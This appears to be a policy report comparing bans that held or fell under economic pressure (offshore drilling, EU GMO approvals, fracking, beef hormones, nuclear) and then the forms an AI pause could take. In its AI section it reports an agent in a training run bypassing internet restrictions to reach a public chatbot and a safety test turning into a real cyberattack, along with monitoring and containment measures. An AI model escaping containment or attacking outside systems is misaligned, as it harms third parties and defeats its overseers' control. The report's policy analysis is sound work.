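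Companies showed little interest in the extra acreage. MarineLink's *81m Acres Opened in Gulf of America Lease Sale* (2026) gives the high bids in the first two of the 30 sales, and Bikales (2026), in *Interior raises $82.7M in Gulf oil and gas lease sale*, reports the third:

| Sale | High bids | Acres that drew bids |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025, before the war | $279.4 million | – |
| March 2026 | About $47 million | About 141,000 |
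| August 2026 | $82.7 million | 330,000 |

The two sales held after the war began appear to be the weakest in the Gulf since at least 2013. Only 12 companies bid in the August sale, on less than one percent of the area offered (Patteson, 2026, *Third Trump Gulf of America offshore oil and gas lease auction*).

High prices may still have encouraged companies to drill on leases they already held. Companies also had little reason to hurry to bid, since another sale was scheduled within months. A lease bought in 2026 may produce no oil until the 2030s, so a price rise matters to a bidder only if it is likely to last. The results are weaker evidence about California, where companies have not been able to bid for 40 years and may hope for larger finds. But they suggest that voters and politicians respond to a fuel price shock faster than companies with money to invest offshore.

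Lawsuits add to the uncertainty. In November 2026 environmental groups sued over the August Gulf oil lease sale because the government held it without an environmental review. They had also challenged the previous two sales (Center for Biological Diversity, *Lawsuit Challenges Third Gulf Oil Lease Sale Held Without Environmental Review*, 2026).

### Why nobody has drilled in the reopened waters

The department has sold no leases in the waters that the 2008 lapse reopened, so nobody has had the right to drill there. Companies still produce oil nearby, off southern California, but on leases that the government sold by the mid-1980s and that the ban never cancelled. The department offered a small area of the eastern Gulf in 2014 and 2016 and received no bids, but the 2006 law had opened that area, not the 2008 lapse.

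The Deepwater Horizon spill explains the years up to 2017 well, but it cannot be the main reason for what happened later, because Obama proposed an Atlantic sale again in 2015 and Trump proposed nine in 2018. Opposition from coastal states is the more persistent cause. It contributed to the 2016 decision and stopped leasing off Florida in 2018 and 2020, even though Trump wanted drilling almost everywhere else. The opponents in Florida belonged to his own party, and he needed to win the state.

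Cost and geology also matter, particularly in the Atlantic. Companies drilled 51 exploratory wells on federal leases there before the mid-1980s, and none went into production. Government geologists have estimated that the federal Atlantic holds about 3.3 billion barrels of recoverable oil, about 4 percent of the total in federal waters, but that estimate relies on old surveys. In 2018 the government cleared five companies to conduct new surveys, but lawsuits delayed the work until the companies' permits expired in 2020.

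Meanwhile, companies learned to extract oil cheaply from shale on land, and American output rose from about 5 million barrels a day in 2008 to more than 13 million. Shale wells cost far less to start than offshore wells and begin producing within months, so oil companies had good reason to invest in Texas rather than off a coast with no pipelines, where residents opposed drilling.

Companies also knew that a lease might prove worthless. Mobil and Marathon had paid $158 million for leases off North Carolina in the 1980s, and Congress then passed a law that kept them from drilling. They got the money back only after the Supreme Court ruled in their favour in 2000.

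Low oil prices alone do not explain the lack of leasing. Oil cost over $90 a barrel for most of 2011 to 2014, about what it had cost when Congress last renewed the ban in December 2007, yet the Atlantic and Pacific stayed closed. Low prices and cheap shale oil probably made it easier for presidents to side with the coastal states, because few companies were pushing hard for leases in these waters.

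### How the EU approved GMO imports without a majority

Almost all the activity that resumed in Europe was trade. On a single day in April 2015, the Commission approved ten GMOs for food and feed, adding to the 58 already on the EU's list. Some of the 58 were older products that companies had re-registered under the 2003 rules, so the list is not an exact count of approvals since the restart. The Commission has added several more in most years since.

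National governments have almost never voted for these products by the required qualified majority, which since 2014 has meant at least 55 percent of the member states, representing at least 65 percent of the EU's population. Since 2011, a draft decision that deadlocks in the committee of member states has gone to an appeal committee of senior national officials instead of to the ministers in the Council.

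Opponents cannot reach that threshold to reject a product while several large countries support it or abstain. After a second deadlock, the decision returns to the Commission, as it did under the 1990 directive. Since the moratorium, the Commission has become more willing to use this power and has done so repeatedly.

The Commission dislikes this role and has tried to change the rules. In April 2015 it proposed letting each government ban the use of imported GMOs on its own territory, so that governments opposed to a product could stop fighting it at EU level. The European Parliament rejected the idea that October by 577 votes to 75. Many members thought it would require border checks inside the EU's single market. In 2017 the Commission proposed that abstentions no longer count in votes on GMOs, but governments did not adopt that either. The Parliament has passed dozens of resolutions objecting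 to individual approvals, but they are not binding.

Europe's livestock farmers were powerful supporters of GMO imports because they would face higher costs without them. The EU buys around 30 million tonnes of soybeans and soybean meal a year, mostly genetically modified and mostly for animal feed. Consumers see little of this trade because EU law requires a label on food made from GMOs but not on meat, milk or eggs from animals that ate them. Shops have largely avoided products that would need the label, so the approvals helped feed merchants far more than anyone hoping to sell modified food to Europeans.

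### Settlements with Canada and Argentina

With import approvals under way, the complainants had less to dispute. Canada settled its WTO case with the EU in July 2009, and Argentina did the same in March 2010. Both settlements mainly provided for regular meetings on biotechnology and market access. Neither required the EU to approve any particular product or allow GMO crops to be grown.

The United States did not sign a settlement of this kind, but it has never revived the retaliation request it suspended in February 2008. American farmers had little reason to push for European farmers to plant the same varieties and compete with them.

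### Planting

The only GMO crop that the EU has approved for planting since the moratorium is Amflora, a potato from the German company BASF that produces starch for paper and glue. The Commission approved it in March 2010, and farmers grew it on small areas for two seasons. In January 2012 BASF stopped selling it and moved the headquarters of its plant biotechnology business to the United States. In December 2013 an EU court annulled the approval because the Commission had not consulted the national governments on a new safety opinion before deciding.

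The old de facto moratorium largely continued for planting, as another application shows. The American company Pioneer applied in 2001 to sell an insect-resistant maize called 1507 for planting. In September 2013 the same court ruled that the Commission had unlawfully failed to move the application forward. The Commission then sent a proposal to the Council, where 19 of the 28 governments opposed it in February 2014. That was too few to reject it, so under the rules the Commission should have approved the maize. It did not approve it then, or after two more deadlocked votes in 2017.

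National governments have also protected one another's bans. In June 2005 ministers rejected Commission proposals to end eight national bans on GMO products, and in March 2009, 22 of 27 governments voted to let Austria and Hungary keep their bans on growing a modified maize. Both votes reached a qualified majority, which governments could not reach when voting on imports. Many governments that accepted or at least tolerated GMO feed thought each country should decide for itself which crops to grow.

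The bans were legally weak because they lacked proper risk assessments, as the WTO panel had pointed out in 2006. EU Directive 2015/412, adopted in March 2015, lets a country ban the planting of an approved GMO for reasons other than safety, such as land use, farm policy or economic effects. During a transition period that ended on 3 October 2015, a government could also ask the company to leave its territory out of the approval, and no company refused. Seventeen countries made this request for their whole territory, as did Wallonia in Belgium, and Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland in the United Kingdom.

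The Commission had hoped that governments would stop blocking approvals for everyone else once they had their own right to refuse. The deadlocked votes of 2017 suggest that few changed their position.

The only GMO crop still grown in the EU is MON 810, an insect-resistant maize approved in 1998, before the moratorium. Its owner applied to renew the approval in 2007. EU governments have never agreed on whether to renew it, and the maize stays legal until they or the Commission decide, so in this one case deadlock has kept a GMO crop on the market. Farmers in Spain and Portugal planted close to 150,000 hectares in 2013, but only about 50,000 a decade later. GMO crops cover about 200 million hectares worldwide.

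Cost partly explains why so few companies have tried to add another. Regnault-Roger, Thibier and Pezzotti (2024), in *Update on Gene Editing in Agriculture in the EU*, put the cost of meeting the EU's GMO rules at several tens of millions of euros in many cases, which in effect limits the market to large multinationals. These companies still pay for import approvals because exporters cannot sell much grain to Europe without them. An approval for planting requires more spending on field trials and may be worthless in most of the countries it covers. In 2013 Monsanto, the owner of MON 810, announced it was withdrawing its applications to plant new GMO crops in the EU. National opposition probably mattered more than the expense, because it made the expense so hard to recover.

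### New rules for gene-edited plants

The EU has recently relaxed its rules for gene editing, a newer group of techniques that can change a plant's own DNA at a chosen point without adding genes from another species. In July 2018 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that plants made this way fell under GMO law, so they faced the same approval procedure as the crops in the WTO case. Some other countries were simplifying their approval procedures. About ten edited varieties are approved for sale in the United States, Canada, Japan, China and the Philippines, according to Regnault-Roger and colleagues.

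The Commission proposed new rules in 2023, and the European Parliament and the Council adopted them on 17 June 2026. European Commission's *New Genomic Techniques (NGTs)* explains how they divide edited plants:

- Category 1 covers plants with changes that could also have come about naturally or through ordinary breeding. Once the authorities have verified this, the law treats them like any other crop, except that their seed carries a label and organic farmers may not use them.
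- Category 2 covers plants with more complex changes. They still need a risk assessment, an approval and a GMO label.

Plants with genes from unrelated species stay under the old law, as do edited plants that tolerate weedkillers or produce their own insecticide. The Parliament insisted on keeping these edited plants out of category 1, according to its press release, which Europe Sun reprinted as *EP adopts new genomic techniques for plants to boost innovation*. Those two traits accounted for most of the crops that the United States, Canada and Argentina had wanted to sell in 2003, so the reform does little for the products that the moratorium held up.

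The reform could matter a great deal for new gene-edited plants. Regnault-Roger and colleagues report that 92 percent of the edits in published studies are small changes to existing genes. Many plants with such edits may qualify for category 1, and small companies could then afford to develop them for Europe. The case for the reform was partly economic. The European Parliament's *New genomic techniques for plants to boost innovation in sustainable agriculture* (2026) says the reform will make farmers more competitive and less dependent on imports. No trade ruling forced the change, although the example of other countries helped.

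The new rules took effect on 16 July 2026 but will apply only from 17 July 2028, according to the European Commission. Before then, the Commission has to decide how companies will prove that a plant belongs in category 1, and edited plants still need the same approval as any other GMO.

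## Similar bans that held or fell under economic pressure

The American offshore drilling ban and the European halt on GMO approvals were chosen for study because they ended under economic pressure, so they cannot be used to estimate how often such pressure works. The same two cases would exist if pressure had ended two moratoria out of three or two out of two hundred. Choosing cases this way also weakens any explanation drawn from them. Industries campaigned hard against both, for example, but if other bans survived equally strong campaigns, campaigning does not explain why these two ended.

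Political scientists call studying only the bans that ended "selecting on the outcome." The remedy is to look at bans that came under similar pressure, whether or not they ended. The US offshore drilling ban is partly such a case, since it survived several jumps in oil prices before it ended. Four others are England's moratorium on fracking, New Zealand's ban on new offshore oil and gas exploration, the EU's ban on hormone-treated beef, and the long halt in American nuclear construction. These are not a random sample, because they are known mostly for the fights over them, and a ban that nobody challenged leaves little record. They can show that strong pressure sometimes fails and suggest why, but they cannot be used to estimate how often it fails.

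### Fracking in England

Fracking breaks up shale rock with high-pressure fluid to release gas, and it can set off small earthquakes. Two tremors in Lancashire led the British government to halt it in England from May 2011 to December 2012, according to *Fracking moratorium* (2022), a timeline from the specialist news site DrillOrDrop. Fracking resumed nearby in 2018 and in August 2019 caused a tremor of magnitude 2.9, the largest from fracking in Britain up to then. On 4 November 2019 ministers announced that they would presume against any further consents until "compelling new evidence" addressed the earthquake risk. The halt would continue if nobody acted, but because it was a policy statement and not a law, a minister could end it by issuing another.

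The pressure came after Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022. By September, international gas prices were at record highs and the government was subsidising energy bills. *England's Fracking Ban Lifted In Bid For Energy Independence* (Sandle, M and Twidale, 2022), a Reuters report, put the predicted cost of the subsidies at more than £100 billion. That is about £1,500 for every person in the country. Liz Truss announced the end of the moratorium on 8 September, two days after becoming prime minister, and her business secretary, Jacob Rees-Mogg, formally lifted it on 22 September.

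The new evidence had not arrived. A British Geological Survey review, which the government published the same day, found that forecasting these earthquakes was still a scientific challenge. Rees-Mogg said instead that people living near the sites should tolerate more risk in the national interest. Many Conservative MPs were angry. Truss had promised that fracking would need local consent but had not worked out how to measure it.

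On 19 October the Labour opposition forced a vote on banning fracking. DrillOrDrop (2022) mentions reports that Conservative MPs were manhandled through the lobby to vote against it. Truss resigned the next day, and her successor, Rishi Sunak, restored the moratorium on 27 October, 35 days after Rees-Mogg had lifted it. No company fracked a well in the meantime. Francis Egan, the head of the fracking company Cuadrilla, said that restoring a halt during an energy crisis "beggars belief" (Cuadrilla, *UK GOVERNMENT REIMPOSES MORATORIUM ON HYDRAULIC FRACTURING IN ENGLAND*, 2022).

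Truss fell mainly because her unfunded tax cuts alarmed the financial markets. Without those cuts, the moratorium might have stayed lifted for much longer, so the case is weaker evidence of a ban's resilience than the dates suggest. But Sunak chose to restore it. The party's 2019 election manifesto had promised no fracking unless science showed "categorically" that it was safe. By keeping that promise, he pleased many of his MPs and gave up little, since shale gas could not have lowered anyone's bill that winter. The governments of Scotland and Wales faced the same gas prices and kept their own moratoria throughout.

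Energy bills were a political problem again in 2026, and the government was paying £100 to up to 20 million households in England to help with them. This time, it also moved to make the fracking ban permanent. On 4 November it introduced the Energy Independence Bill, which would end new licences for oil and gas exploration but let companies keep producing in areas already under licence (Department for Energy Security and Net Zero, *Energy reforms to cut bills and put power back in people's hands*, 2026). The bill would also block fracking permanently (Holder, *Energy Independence Bill*, 2026). Friends of the Earth had pointed out in *Tell the Prime Minister to make the fracking ban permanent* that any future government could easily drop a moratorium that was not in law, and that the opposition party Reform UK wanted to drill. If the bill passes, a government that wants to allow fracking will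 need a majority in Parliament to change the law.

### Offshore exploration in New Zealand

New Zealand's Labour government stopped offering new exploration permits in 2018, except on land in Taranaki, the region that produces the country's oil and gas. Companies kept their existing permits, but the area under permit fell from about 88,000 square kilometres to 6,000 by January 2024, according to MBIE's *Regulatory Impact Statement* (2024), the business ministry's analysis of the planned repeal. Chevron and Equinor were among the oil companies that gave up their permits.

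The ban was not the only reason. Companies drilled an average of 34 wells a year from 2002 to 2014, but fewer than ten a year after that, following a crash in the world oil price. Dempsey (2024) reports in *NZ’s gas shortage was not caused by the offshore exploration ban* that offshore permits had already dropped from about six a year to one a year in the two years before the ban.

Wholesale electricity prices jumped in the winter of 2024 because the lakes that feed New Zealand's hydroelectric dams were low, the wind was weak and gas production was falling. They rose from roughly NZ$300 a megawatt-hour in July to over NZ$800 in early August, according to the Electricity Authority's *What was behind high wholesale electricity prices*. Gas, which had historically cost less than NZ$10 a gigajoule, reached NZ$50. Most households paid fixed prices and were protected, so the cost fell mainly on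 industry. In August the cabinet promised a law by the end of the year to reverse the exploration ban.

A change of government explains the repeal better than the price spike does. The governing parties agreed to repeal the ban when they formed their coalition in 2023, and the ministry finished its analysis of the repeal in May 2024, two months before prices rose sharply. Worry about declining gas supplies was already part of the case for repeal. The spike made that case easier to argue, but it does not seem to have sped up the repeal. Parliament passed the law only in August 2025, more than seven months after the cabinet's deadline.

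Dempsey also thought that the ban had not caused the shortage. The country's fastest offshore development took six years to go from discovery to production, so a field found after 2018 would probably not have been ready by 2024. High prices strengthened the case for lifting the ban, as they had for American drilling in 2008, although neither measure could lower prices for years.

Officials had warned that repeal alone might not bring investment back, so the government offered NZ$200 million to cover up to 15 percent of the cost of new projects (Argus Media's *New Zealand oil, gas exploration to reopen in September* (2025)). RNZ's *First offshore oil and gas exploration permit since ban under official consideration* (2026) reports that the first applicant was EnZed Energy, an Australian firm incorporated weeks before the ban ended, and that nobody bid against it. By July 2026 seven companies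 were seeking offshore permits. Reuters' *New Zealand gas exploration interest picks up after years in doldrums* (2026) describes them as racing to get one before November's election, because Labour had promised to restore the ban but honour existing permits.

EnZed received its permit on 29 July, the first since the repeal. Reuters' *New Zealand grants first offshore petroleum permit since reversing exploration ban* (2026) reports that the company will start by studying existing seismic data. The ministry estimates that it takes at least seven years to get from discovery to production, so any gas EnZed finds would not be supplied until well into the 2030s.

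Labour cannot restore the ban soon. The final election count gave the governing coalition 65 of 130 seats, Labour and its allies 58, and a party called Opportunity the other seven (MacManus, 2026, *The final 2026 election results are in, but who actually won?*). Opportunity's main climate condition for supporting a government is to keep the Paris Agreement and the country's Climate Change Commission, according to News Wire's *Opportunity says the status quo on climate would meet its coalition bottom line* (2026), and neither would bring the ban back. But Dempsey blames the ban's short life on its lack of cross-party support, and the repeal lacks it too, which matters to companies because they have to plan for longer than one term of parliament.

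### Hormone-treated beef in the European Union

Since January 1989 the EU has banned imports of meat from animals treated with growth hormones. American farmers give the hormones to about 90 percent of feedlot cattle, which then grow faster on less feed. The Congressional Research Service's *The U.S.-EU Beef Hormone Dispute* traces the ban to a scare in the 1970s, when the public linked hormonal irregularities among Italian adolescents to illegal hormone use in French veal. European cattle farmers also had reason to support the ban, because it kept out cheaper beef.

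The United States responded at once with 100 percent tariffs on European goods worth about $93 million a year, and kept them until 1996. It then took the dispute to the new WTO. In February 1998 the WTO's Appellate Body confirmed that the ban broke the SPS Agreement because the EU had not based it on a proper risk assessment. The EU missed the 13 May 1999 deadline to comply.

The two sides then disagreed over the value of the lost trade. The United States asked to retaliate against $202 million of goods a year, while the EU put the damage at no more than about $53 million, according to the WTO arbitration report. The arbitrators settled on $116.8 million. From July 1999, American importers of Roquefort cheese, truffles, Dijon mustard and other listed goods paid a 100 percent tariff. Canada targeted another $11 million of goods (Wilson, in *EU retains beef ban despite ruling*). The $116.8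 million works out at about 31 cents a year for each EU resident.

The tariffs did not change the policy. At a U.S. Senate hearing, one speaker complained that Europeans were still selling the listed goods in the United States despite the duties. Washington left British products off the list because Britain supported lifting the ban, but other governments did not follow its example. The EU offered better access for other exports as compensation, but the United States had refused by late 2000, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The European Union's Ban on Hormone-Treated Meat* (2000).

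Meanwhile the EU tried to supply the missing scientific evidence. It commissioned 17 studies, and in 2003 it replaced the old ban with a permanent ban on oestradiol, a hormone its scientists considered carcinogenic, and a provisional ban on five other hormones. American officials said the studies contained nothing new and did not amount to a risk assessment. In October 2008 the Appellate Body allowed both the US sanctions and the EU ban to remain in place.

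A deal in May 2009 largely settled the matter. The EU agreed to let in 20,000 tonnes of hormone-free beef a year without duty, a quota later raised to 45,000, and the United States cut and then suspended its tariffs. Ranchers in Australia, Uruguay and Argentina soon filled much of the quota, and in December 2016 the United States took steps to bring the tariffs back. In 2019 the EU agreed to reserve most of the quota for American beef. The ban is still in force, and USTR's *Measures concerning meat and meat products (hormones)* lists the case as "Pending".

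### Why the hormone ban held and the GMO halt did not

The same complainant brought both cases against the EU under the same agreement, which makes this the most useful comparison of the four. It rules out some obvious explanations for why the EU held out in only one case. European consumers were hostile to both products, and the penalties were heavier in the case the EU resisted. It lived with American sanctions over hormones for a decade, but started approving GMOs before the WTO had ruled.

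To satisfy the complaint about its hormone ban, the EU would have had to pass a new law that most of its governments opposed, whereas the Commission could resolve the complaint about the GMO halt by using powers it already had.

The rulings also left the EU different ways to comply. A government that has banned something without a risk assessment can commission one, as the EU spent years doing, while a government that has delayed a decision too long can only make the decision. The national bans on approved GMO products support this reading, since they broke the same rule as the hormone ban and most outlasted the general halt.

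European cattle farmers defended the hormone ban because they gained from keeping American beef out, whereas farmers who depended on imported feed wanted GMO approvals.

Exporters could also adapt to the hormone ban more easily than to the GMO moratorium. A rancher can raise some cattle without hormones and sell the beef to Europe at a premium, so a quota for such beef was worth having. Grain traders had more difficulty separating out GMO varieties.

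The GMO halt was supposed to end once new labelling laws were in place, whereas the hormone ban had no planned end. This limits the comparison, because some of the hormone ban's apparent resistance to pressure may simply reflect that it was a permanent measure and the GMO halt a temporary one.

### Nuclear construction in the United States

In 1973 the US Atomic Energy Commission projected that nuclear plants would generate 55.8 percent of the country's electricity by 2000. The share reached about 20 percent in the late 1980s and stayed there. Nobody started building a new commercial reactor between 1978 and 2013, although utilities finished some of those already under way.

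No federal law banned the construction of nuclear plants, but the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which took over safety regulation in 1975, kept adding requirements, especially after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. Each one could make a plant slower and more expensive to build. Several states went further, including California, which in 1976 barred new plants until the country had an approved way to dispose of their waste. The country still lacks one.

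Some people say restrictions halted US reactor construction for decades despite its enormous economic value. The main objection is that cost stopped the reactors. Utilities were cancelling orders well before Three Mile Island, because electricity demand was growing more slowly than expected and high interest rates made it expensive to borrow for a plant that would take ten years to build. They could use coal instead, and later cheap gas. When Congress offered tax credits and loan guarantees in 2005, only two projects reached construction. The owners of the South Carolina project abandoned it in 2017. At the Vogtle plant in Georgia, the first new reactor opened in 2023, about seven years late, and the project cost more than twice its original estimate.

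Cost and restriction are hard to separate, though. Safety rules account for part of the cost, and Vogtle was expensive partly because the country had lost many of its experienced builders and suppliers after 35 years without starting construction on a new reactor. Both explanations are probably partly true. Either way, pressure to resume was weaker than the 1973 projection implies, because American utilities could burn other fuels. France had little coal or gas, and it built more than 50 reactors after the 1973 oil shock.

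The nuclear case is therefore poor evidence that a ban can withstand strong economic pressure. It better shows how durable a halt can be when it has several causes. Someone who wanted new American reactors in 1990 would have had to change safety rules, state laws, financing and the price of coal, rather than just campaign for a clause to lapse or a minister to sign a statement.

### Features that went with survival

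| Case | Economic pressure | What it took to end the ban | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| English fracking | Bill subsidies of over £100 billion (2022) | A minister's statement | Lifted for 35 days, then back in force |
| New Zealand exploration | Wholesale electricity at over NZ$800 (2024) | A law from a one-chamber parliament | Repealed in 2025 |
| EU hormone beef | US sanctions on $116.8 million of goods a year | A new EU law | In force since 1989 |
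| US nuclear construction | Weak while coal and gas were cheap | Changes to many rules and costs | No new starts from 1978 to 2013 |
| US offshore drilling | Petrol at over $4 a gallon (2008) | Failure to renew a clause | Lapsed in 2008 |
| EU GMO approvals | WTO complaint (2003) | Commission decisions | Imports resumed in 2004; planting mostly did not |

The size of the economic pressure is a poor predictor of whether a ban holds. Britain faced by far the largest cost and reinstated its moratorium within five weeks of lifting it, while the EU resumed GMO approvals over a trade loss of at most a few hundred million dollars a year.

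The number of people who must agree to end a ban fits the cases better. The hormone ban could be ended only by a new law that most EU governments opposed, and it held. One official body or a refusal to renew was enough to end the drilling clause, the GMO halt and, briefly, the fracking moratorium. New Zealand's ban was an act of parliament, but a government with a majority in a single-chamber parliament can easily repeal an act. A ban that is easy to end can also be easy to restore. Sunak could restore the fracking moratorium as quickly as Truss had lifted it, although the American drilling clause could not come back without a new vote in Congress.

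Public support seems to help a ban survive, though not reliably. It probably saved the fracking moratorium, and its absence hurt the drilling ban, but GMO imports resumed even though most Europeans disliked GMO food. The effect of who pays is less clear. American drivers paid for expensive oil and turned against the drilling ban. British households also paid a great deal, yet the fracking moratorium returned, while New Zealand's ban fell although most households were protected from the price spike. Voters may have to blame a ban for their bills before the bills threaten it.

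Concessions short of repeal helped when they gave the complaining side something it could use. The beef quota eventually did this, as did the GMO import approvals. British subsidies made high prices easier to bear but produced no gas. The House Democrats' drilling bill of September 2008 came too late, when their opponents already expected full repeal.

Six cases are too few to separate these explanations, particularly since the features tend to occur together. A popular ban is more likely to become law and to win concessions that protect it. Six cases are also too few to estimate how often pressure succeeds. If the four new cases were a random sample and we started with no idea of the true rate, the 90 percent range for the share of bans that end would be about 19 to 81 percent with English fracking counted as a ban that ended (two of four). With it counted as a ban that held (one of four),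 the range would be about 8 to 66 percent. The real uncertainty is wider because the cases are not a random sample and the nuclear halt may not have been a ban.

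## The forms an AI pause could take and who could end each

Nobody has yet imposed an AI pause on the whole industry. But in 2026 one company paused twice on its own, six companies signed a voluntary agreement on safety, and members of Congress drafted bills that would let the government block new models. Campaigners have also drafted a treaty. These forms differ in who could end a pause, what would happen if nobody acted, and the consequences of breaking the rules.

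### Pauses by a single company

On 18 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it had stopped some training of its newest models for two weeks. The halt covered reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gives two reasons. In July a safety test had turned into a real cyberattack on Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI also had early evidence that Astra, a model it was about to release, might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability in the company's safety rules.

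OpenAI had restarted part of the work by the day of the announcement, according to Liu (2026), in *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*, a report for the Chinese business news outlet Yicai. The largest planned run stayed on hold while OpenAI used smaller ones to see how the models behaved. OpenAI had also built a monitoring system meant to raise an alarm within 30 minutes of suspicious activity. It estimated that the monitoring used about 20 percent as much computing power as the work it monitored, so some of the expense continued after the pause. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, adds that OpenAI moved resources into safety work.

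The September pause was broader. On 20 September, OpenAI stopped training, evaluation and tool-based use of its most capable models because an agent in a training run had bypassed the company's internet restrictions and reached a public chatbot (IANS, *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models*, 2026). Work resumed on 1 October. OpenAI's later statements about what had changed mostly concern containment. *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* (Campbell, 2026) reported on 23 October that the company would no longer give frontier models internet access during training. In November, OpenAI said it could stop a model's output within 35 seconds of a halt order.

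OpenAI's managers decided when each pause began and ended. They could have restarted on any day without legal consequences, because the company had promised nothing to anyone else. Outsiders could not check its reasons for pausing. Liu quotes online commenters who suspected that "safety pause" might become a standard excuse for a training run that had gone badly. The timing counts somewhat against that suspicion, because investors were already complaining that OpenAI's revenue was growing too slowly, and a delay would not have reassured them.

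The managers' judgement is a more serious weakness. On 29 September, while the pause was still in force, The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) notes that the report came out while OpenAI was presenting new products designed to make AI more independent.

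The two pauses lasted 25 days in all. Lifland thought even a six-week delay to a training run would hardly matter, so they probably did little to slow the field.

### The White House accord

On 29 September President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's new official term for AI of any kind.) Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control that companies should set up:

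- internal controls that track what a model can do and how it behaves, in training and in use;
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work;
- an outside auditor or evaluator who checks them again;
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure that the company fixes any problems.

The accord is an example of what a voluntary slowdown might look like and how weakly it would bind the companies, though the accord itself does not slow anything down. The companies had already adopted several of these practices, according to *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* (Deutscher, 2026). Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it creates no legal requirements. A company that ignored it would risk bad publicity and perhaps the president's anger. The text leaves open that laws might eventually follow, and Amodei, who signed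 it for Anthropic, told reporters it was only "a start".

Any signatory could leave such an agreement, and a slowdown clause would have given each a commercial reason to leave first. If one company resumed work, the other five would be under pressure to do the same, so the agreement would last only until the least committed one left. Competitors who agree to slow down also face legal risk, and chatbot subscribers had already brought an antitrust suit over the companies' calls for a slowdown.

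The government has since tried to strengthen the accord. A White House body called the SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

### Three proposals in Congress

Hashim and colleagues also compare the three main proposals for a federal law, as they stood in early December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

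| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act (draft) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Lori Trahan (Democrat) | Adam Schiff (Democrat) | Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs (Democrats), Celeste Maloy (Republican) |
| Release of a new model | Government could block it | Needs approval first | Commerce secretary could block it |
| Who tests models | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
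| Limits on the growth of capabilities | No | No | Yes, if the regulator sets them |

Congress had considered milder and stronger bills earlier in the year. A July bill from Ted Lieu would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies (Roll Call, *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill*, 2026). In September Bernie Sanders proposed to ban superintelligence permanently and create a cabinet department for AI (Barrett, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*, 2026). A permanent ban is not a moratorium, but a later Congress could repeal it.

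None of these proposals is close to becoming law. Targeted News Service dates Schiff's bill to 3 December, a month before the current Congress ends and all unpassed bills expire. Sponsors can reintroduce their bills in January, when Democrats take control of Congress, but Trump has resisted new AI safety rules and could veto the bills. Once a law was in force, however, a president who wanted to keep it could veto its repeal.

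State laws would make a pause harder to end. The original FRONTIER Act, which Republican Jay Obernolte sponsored in July, would have set uniform national standards to avoid a patchwork of state rules (Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026)). None of the December proposals would override stronger state laws. If California had a stricter rule, that rule would stay in force even after the federal one was repealed.

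Officials' orders under such a law would be much easier to end than the law itself. The SAFE AI draft would allow the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office in the Commerce Department, to limit how fast companies increase their models' capabilities and to require enough human oversight to rule out fully automated AI research. But the draft would not oblige CAISI to set a limit, and officials could presumably relax one without asking Congress.

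Most of the draft's measures would take effect 18 months after it became law. If the president signed it in January 2027, they would begin in July 2028, and the Trump administration would administer them for the first six months. The commerce secretary's power to order an emergency halt would take effect almost immediately.

A breach would cost more under the SAFE AI draft than under the accord. The sponsors promise civil penalties in a release from the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). The draft would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. If a company's model attacked someone else's computers, the liability could easily exceed the penalty.

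### How an approval rule could become a moratorium

Under the MONITOR Act, a company would need approval before releasing an advanced model. If the regulator stopped giving approvals, no company could legally release one, although no law or official had declared a halt. The European moratorium on GMO approvals worked much the same way and lasted more than five years.

Approvals could stop without anyone planning a pause. The regulator might not have finished writing its standards, might keep asking companies for more tests, or might have a head who refuses to sign anything for months after a serious accident. Congress could also cut off funding for approvals with the kind of clause that once stopped offshore leasing. From 1992, Congress barred the federal firearms bureau from spending money on applications to restore individuals' gun rights. The Supreme Court ruled in 2002 that the bureau's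 failure to act was not a refusal that a court could overturn.

A power to block releases has the opposite default, because a model comes out unless officials act to stop it. A licensing law could work the same way if it let companies release a model whenever the regulator missed a deadline. That would prevent an accidental moratorium, but an understaffed regulator might then let a dangerous model through. The law would also need to keep officials from pausing the deadline by asking further questions, as European authorities did.

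Stalled approvals would hurt sales more than research, because a company could still train new models and use them to help build their successors. The SAFE AI draft goes further than a rule on releases by having government evaluators test a model before the company uses it internally.

The United States may already have an informal version of an approval rule. Hashim and colleagues write that the MONITOR Act would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current approach. Because that approach isn't set in law, the president could drop it at any time. He could also tighten it without Congress, although a company might challenge him in court.

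### Treaties

The mildest international proposal is the July staff letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. It asks only for the tools to slow AI, so countries would have no commitment to leave or break. Its signers included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and both Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed it (Stan (2026), in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*).

In September, Amodei proposed a firmer arrangement in which democratic governments would first agree limits with their own companies, then seek coordination with authoritarian governments as far as they could verify compliance. By November the White House had taken steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. Amodei welcomed this but insisted that export controls stay in place.

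The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian group that favours a halt, published a full draft agreement in November 2025. Under the draft, a coalition led by the United States and China would cap the size of training runs, ban some research and check compliance by tracking AI chips. The restrictions would last until AI development could continue without the risk of catastrophe.

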